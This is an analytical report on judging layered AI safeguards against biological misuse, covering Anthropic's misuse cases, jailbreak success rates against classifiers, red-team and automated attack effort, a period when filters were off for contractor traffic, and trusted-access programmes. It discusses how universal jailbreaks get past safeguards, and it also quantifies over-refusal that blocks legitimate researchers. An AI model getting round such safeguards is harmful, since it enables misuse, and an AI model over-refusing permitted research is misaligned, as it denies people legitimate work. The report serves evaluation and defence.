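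This is a good reply to the claim that one provider's safeguard is pointless, but it weakens as freely available models catch up, because restricting a leading model then brings less benefit. Marshall and colleagues note that models with public weights still trail the leading closed ones but are steadily improving. An evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with the best alternative whenever a capable new model appears, even if the safeguard has not changed.

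### Anthropic's five cases

Trials and benchmarks use volunteers and invented questions. Evidence about real misuse is much rarer, and most of it comes from the companies that make the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report describes five cases of dual-use biological research, and Anthropic responded by banning accounts and strengthening its safeguards.

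*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of the five cases, researchers wanted help with work that makes dangerous viruses more harmful or more transmissible in order to study them. Scientists disagree about whether such work is worth the risk, but it can have a public health purpose, so a request for help with it does not prove that someone intends to build a weapon.

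Anthropic acknowledges this uncertainty. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced" in an interview quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The company told reporters that it erred on the side of caution in every case because the possible consequences were so serious. Some of the people it blocked may have been doing legitimate research.

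Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are involved in significant dual-use research and "routinely evade our access controls". It does not present them as proof that Claude made an attack more likely. Bettelheim and Owens quote its conclusion that they are "evidence not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Anthropic argues that providers need information about accounts and institutions to judge who is legitimate, and must retain some data to detect misuse.

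The cases cannot show how common biological misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel examples from only the misuse it had detected. A rise in the number of cases might mean more misuse or better detection.

A more encouraging result has the same problem. Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic reports involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and that was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs without permission. All the others involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The stricter safeguards on the newer models may have worked, but people who wanted help with biology may instead have used the older models, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

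The five cases also involve different people from the two uplift studies. Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts who thought the main danger was that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled actors, which is the danger the studies of novices address. The people in Anthropic's cases were researchers, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and may already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked. They might gain more from a correct answer than a novice would, or less, because they already know much of what the model could tell them. Estimating the risk from such users would require trials with trained biologists working on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

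## Judging whether the layers together are enough

A company that has tested each layer separately can multiply the failure rates to get a combined rate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety training misses 10% of dangerous questions and an external filter also misses 10%. Multiplying the two gives 1% that get past both, which is correct only if a dangerous question that gets past safety training is no more likely than any other to get past the filter.

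The rule that always holds uses a conditional rate:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose safety training and the filter each stop 90% of harmful questions when tested separately. If their failures are independent, the filter misses 10% of the questions that safety training misses, and the assistant lets through 1% overall. If the filter misses exactly the questions that safety training misses, it stops none of them, and the assistant lets through 10%, as if it had no filter. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine how much the two layers let through together.

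Layers often miss the same dangerous questions simply because some questions are harder to judge. Suppose there are two layers and 100 dangerous questions. Ninety are plainly worded, and each layer misses 2% of them. The other ten hide their purpose, and each layer misses 82% of them. Each layer then misses 10% overall, and multiplying those rates predicts that both will miss one question in 100. Even if the layers err independently within each group, both would miss about 6.8 on average, nearly seven times as many.

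Layers from one developer can also fail together because they may have the same gaps. The developer may base the training examples for the built-in safeguards and the filters on the same policy and generate them with the same model. An identity check uses different information from a filter that reads text, so those two are more likely to fail independently. But some events remove several layers at once. Anyone who stole the model's weights, for example, would avoid the filters, account checks and monitoring.

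### A conditional rate from published results

The success rates of synthetic jailbreaks against Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter, 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, give a conditional rate:

4.4% ÷ 86% ≈ 5.1%

About one in 20 of the attacks that beat the model's safety training also beat the classifiers. This figure already accounts for any tendency of the layers to fail on the same attacks, because it comes from testing the same attacks with and without the classifiers. But it holds only for that set of attacks. For someone who has a universal jailbreak, close to 100% of the attacks that beat the safety training also beat the classifiers.

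A success rate per attempt is also a poor guide to how likely a person who keeps trying is to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one success 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from failures will do better than this, and one who repeats a hopeless approach will do worse.

### False refusals add up too

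Two layers that each refuse 5% of legitimate questions will together refuse between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how much they overlap:

B = b₁ + b₂ − (share that both refuse)

If the layers' errors are independent, together they refuse 9.75% of legitimate questions. Five layers that each refuse 2% would together refuse 9.6%. Each layer's team might consider its own rate tolerable, even though users would have almost one in ten legitimate questions refused.

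A second filter that closely resembles the first will refuse mostly the same legitimate questions, so it will add few false refusals, but it will also catch little that the first one missed. A filter that works differently is likely to add more protection and more false refusals.

### Anthropic's case for its 2025 safeguards

A combined test should report results for each layer alone and for all of them together, using the same dangerous and legitimate questions. Determined attackers usually get through eventually, so the test should also report how much skilled work they need to get past all the layers, how useful the model is to them afterwards, and how long the developer takes to fix the fault. Two assistants that block the same share of questions could differ greatly on these measures.

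SecureBio asks developers for two versions of a model before release, one as close as possible to the deployed product and one without safety filters or safety fine-tuning. Comparing the two versions shows the combined effect of the layers, but not what each one adds.

Anthropic's redacted *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) is the most detailed public example of such an assessment. It argues that the company's safeguards met its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

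ASL-3 requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse. To meet its seven criteria, Anthropic must map the likely threats, use several layers of defence, test them with red teams, repair breaches quickly, monitor the system, control exemptions for trusted users, and cover models that run on other companies' platforms.

Anthropic set no numerical target for robustness because it thought nobody could quantify the risk with confidence. Instead, it asked whether the safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. This is reasonable given how little data there is on the risk, but without numbers it is hard to establish that safeguards have failed the standard. The published version of the standard includes no threshold at which a red-team result would have counted as a failure.

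The argument also depends on Anthropic's assumption that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks that keep the model's answers detailed and accurate. It acknowledged that its protection was weaker against someone who needed only a little help or chose an approach its classifiers didn't target.

#### Results before release

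To test the new classifiers, Anthropic made 10,000 attack prompts by transforming 25 biology questions. The classifiers blocked the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of cases. This is strong evidence about those transformations but much weaker evidence about other questions.

The new system blocked 98.3% of attacks collected from an earlier bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find faults. Its predecessor blocked 93.1%, so the share missed fell by about three-quarters. But the attackers had written those prompts for an early version of the classifiers and had no chance to adapt to the new system.

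The published results include only combined figures for the input and output classifiers and no rate for safety training alone, so a reader can't tell how much each layer added or whether the layers failed on the same prompts.

Anthropic also reported that the classifiers blocked 64.6% of the prompts or answers in the WMDP proxy questions and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test, and presented these figures as evidence of broad coverage. But both tests leave out the most hazardous material, so a virologist could reasonably read them as a sign of heavy over-refusal.

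#### What attackers got after breaking through

Anthropic relied on its public demonstration with the chemical-weapons filter to estimate the effort needed to get past the safeguards. The four people who completed all eight questions each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with a mean of 50 hours. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to defeat because they were smaller and had a lower target for false positives.

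Anthropic then compared how detailed the jailbroken answers were with how detailed a model's answers were without safeguards. The average scores for the eight questions add up to 38.7 points for the jailbroken answers, which is 69% of the total of about 56 for the unguarded ones. Anthropic concluded that many jailbreaks make the model less capable.

The scores only weakly support that conclusion. Participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, and on six of the eight questions the average jailbroken score was within 0.2 points of that mark. The missing detail may therefore be due more to the contest rules than to any damage to the model. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unguarded ones.

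A preliminary trial with people provides better evidence. Anthropic recruited 24 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience and split them into three groups of eight. They had up to 16 hours to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. One group used only the internet, another also had a model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak.

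The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. This suggests that getting past a safeguard does not always restore the help it was meant to withhold.

But the groups were too small to rule out that the jailbreak provided useful help. A comparison between two groups of eight has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. Anthropic tested only one jailbreak and warned against applying the result to others. The participants also wrote plans but did no laboratory work, so the trial provides little evidence about whether anyone could have carried the plans out.

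### How long a safeguard holds, and how long a repair takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models from several developers and found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. But finding one for biological misuse took experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier.

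*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of the results, says that the time needed to break the safeguards rose from minutes to several hours and that protection still varies between companies. The improvement is real, but the 40-fold figure sounds more reassuring than it should because the starting point was so low. If the earlier model's safeguards had been broken in ten minutes, a 40-fold increase would still be less than seven hours, or about one working day for an expert. The figure also compares only two models, so it does not show that the whole industry improved at that rate.

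Hours of human effort are becoming a less reliable measure of whether safeguards are enough. In October 2026, Anthropic reported testing an automated red-teaming system against human submissions to its bug bounties for biological weapons classifiers. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other.

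It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The two periods are not directly comparable because bounty participants do not work around the clock, and Anthropic may know its own classifiers better than outsiders do. Still, a developer that reports only how long human attackers needed may now greatly overestimate how long its safeguards would hold. The developer should also report which tools the attackers used and how much computation they had.

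The same automation helps defenders if they find a weakness first. For the ASL-3 report, Anthropic had a language model write variations of known attacks and trained a new classifier on them. Anthropic used the older half of about 16,000 red-team prompts to prepare the defence and the newer half to test it. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could take days. The repair raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably fix this. Without such a correction, a series of repairs that each seem successful could gradually make an assistant useless to researchers.

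The test was probably easier than fixing a new kind of failure, because the later attacks came from the same red-teaming programme as the earlier ones. Anthropic expected some attacks to require new defences that would take weeks or months to develop.

The time to train a new classifier is also only part of the period during which users can exploit a fault:

exposure = time to discover + time to repair + time to deploy

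Anthropic planned to find faults through the bounty, through contractors who watch public forums and black markets, and through slower classifiers that review past conversations. It also planned to run these classifiers on bounty traffic and count how many successful attackers they flagged. This is a good way to test monitoring, because the developer already knows which users got through.

Anthropic's one numerical prediction was that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. Days without one would interrupt someone who needed continuous guidance but would matter much less to someone who needed only occasional answers. The prediction is valuable mainly because outsiders could check it if Anthropic published the actual number of days.

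### What newer system cards report

Before mid-2025, leading developers generally argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities in biology. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI then began to say that their strongest models might have such abilities. Their claims that these models were safe to release therefore depended on the safeguards. The post describes the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI as decent but incomplete, and reports finding almost no information about Google DeepMind's safeguards.

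The newer documents do not always report tests of the safeguards that such claims depend on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The card has sections on the coverage and robustness of the cybersecurity safeguards, but no equivalent for biology.

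One result shows a system prompt making up for weaker built-in safeguards. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it handled them better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer service. These tests cover harmful requests in general, so the improvement for biology could be larger or smaller.

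Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls the model's biology safeguards strong and gives them as a reason it can be available to everyone. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the system card's results on biological capability. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

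Anthropic decided that the new model still fell short of its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that Anthropic should make clear what result would have crossed it. If a model becomes considerably more useful to experts without crossing a threshold, readers also need to know whether the earlier safeguards are still enough and which new test supports that view.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

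There is no common standard for judging whether layered safeguards are enough. The Frontier Model Forum's catalogue of safeguards does not identify the best combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. Governments have also had to improvise. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that officials raised concerns about Fable's safeguards through informal channels.

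The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed a more systematic approach in June 2026. Its paper, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, makes seven recommendations. The table compares them with the ASL-3 report, which Anthropic published a year earlier without such a standard to follow.

| GovAI's recommendation | What the ASL-3 report provides |
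|---|---|
| 1. Results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, with false-positive rates | Overall block rates on two public benchmarks, without a breakdown by risk |
| 2. Standard reporting of how easily attackers bypass the safeguards and how the model performs afterwards | Hours and answer scores for an earlier filter, plus the 24-person trial |
| 3. A verdict for each major deployment | No published details for other companies' platforms |
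| 4. Requirements that become stricter as uplift rises within a capability tier | One standard for the whole tier |
| 5. An account of how the developer reassesses and updates its safeguards | A review at least once a year, and corrective action within 30 days of an important change |
| 6. Trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable | Exemptions after manual vetting |
| 7. Compensating oversight where restrictions are looser | Monitoring of exempt customers, security requirements and searches for leaked access keys |

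Shared benchmarks would help most with comparing companies. BioTIER, from Marshall and colleagues, is a plausible candidate. But a benchmark of single questions can't measure how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard or how long it takes to repair it, so GovAI is right to ask for those results separately.

Re-testing matters because providers alter their filters after release, as the repeated tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro showed, and attackers acquire better tools. A sensible rule would require a new test after any change to the model, the filters or the system prompt, and tests at fixed intervals even if the developer has changed nothing.

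### Why each deployment needs its own verdict

A safeguard protects only the access paths on which it is running. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons had been off for contractors' traffic for eleven months, as recounted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 133 million figure measures how much traffic went through without these classifiers, not whether any of those users sought dangerous help.

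Red-team tests of the main product would not have revealed this gap, and an average across all traffic could have hidden it. Suppose 99% of traffic goes through a path that misses 1% of dangerous questions, and the other 1% goes through a path that misses 90%. The average miss rate is only 1.9%, but anyone who can use the weaker path faces almost no barrier.

Evaluators should list every way to reach the model, including its apps, its API, partners' cloud platforms, trusted-access programmes and contractors' accounts, and check which layers are running on each. A provider can automate much of this by regularly sending harmless test messages that its filters are set to block, and raising an alarm when one gets an answer.

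GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine results from across a deployment's safeguards, including access controls and monitoring after release. The levels would indicate whether the safeguards are adequate against different kinds of attacker. For instance, they might be adequate against a novice who copies a public jailbreak, but not against a skilled team that develops its own.

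The difficult part is deciding how to combine the results. A strong layer can reasonably compensate for a weak one on the same access path. For example, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 may be well protected without real-time blocking if OpenAI's vetting works. But a strong path does not make up for a weak one that the same attacker can use. A composite level should therefore give credit for layers that work together on one path, and the provider's overall level for a type of attacker should be no higher than that of the weakest path open to that attacker.

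The framework is preliminary and, according to the paper, has not gone through formal peer review. Researchers would still need to test whether deployments with higher levels withstand more attacks. Until then, a single level should appear only alongside the separate results.

### Trusted access and the researchers it leaves out

Strict safeguards for the public make trusted access more important for scientists. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5. It acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology.

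*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, recommends a similar arrangement for specialised biological tools. Developers would assess each tool's risk, offer different tiers of access and verify that users are legitimate. NTI argues that API access with appropriate oversight could let more people use these tools responsibly.

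Vetting is also a layer, and it can fail by admitting someone dangerous or by excluding a legitimate researcher. Independent scientists, small companies and universities that the provider doesn't know are likely to find it hardest to prove who they are and why they need access. Nationality may matter too. Anthropic announced that it had restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after export controls were lifted, which suggests that a laboratory's access can depend on decisions unrelated to its own conduct.

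An access programme can work well for its members and still leave most refusals of legitimate questions in place. For example, of 1,000 legitimate researchers, 600 might apply and 480 gain access. If members have 2% of their questions refused and the other 520 researchers have 30% refused, the average refusal rate is still 16.6%. A provider should therefore publish how many people apply, how many it accepts, how long they wait and how many appeals succeed, broken down by country and type of institution.

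Admitting the wrong person is more serious because approval also loosens the filters, so two layers fail together. GovAI wants compensating oversight for this reason. That oversight will add little if it relies on the same documents that misled the people who approved the account. Checking whether the person's use of the model matches the stated project would provide more independent evidence, as would having the institution periodically confirm the work.

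Under such monitoring, honest researchers may have to let a provider keep and inspect their unpublished work, and some hospitals or companies may not be able to agree to that. A provider could offer them an option between full monitoring and the public assistant, with somewhat stricter filters and less data retention.

### How much to publish, and who should write the tests

Publishing details of a safeguard's failures can help attackers. A list of successful prompts would be dangerous, and even a table of failure rates by topic could show attackers which topics to focus on. Withholding these details, however, conflicts with GovAI's request for results by category of biological risk. Marshall and colleagues handled this conflict by publishing results for separate themes without naming the themes.

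Secrecy also protects developers from criticism. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the methods and results of many biological risk evaluations are very opaque, and doubts that concern about hazardous information fully explains this opacity. There is a strong argument for keeping prompts and methods secret, but a weak one for withholding most outcomes. It would help a buyer a great deal, and an attacker very little, to know that a repair took three days or that a filter refused 20% of legitimate research questions.

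The more sensitive results could go to an independent evaluator with authority to publish a verdict. The public would still have to trust the evaluator but would no longer rely entirely on the company that sells the model.

If every developer tunes its safeguards to the same benchmark, the safeguards may all block the same questions and miss the same ones. Someone refused by one assistant would then be no more likely to get an answer from another if the benchmark covers the question, but would be more likely to get answers to many questions it omits. Epoch AI found that models quickly reach the maximum scores on public biology benchmarks, which measure what models can do. Public safeguard benchmarks could lose their value in the same way.

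A standard can reduce this risk by keeping some questions private, replacing them regularly and commissioning a second test from people who had no part in the first. The evaluators could then check which attacks get past several providers at once. If two assistants each miss 5% of the attacks and their failures are independent, about 0.25% of the attacks would get past both. An overlap of 4% would suggest that the assistants share a weakness, even though each stopped 95% of the attacks.
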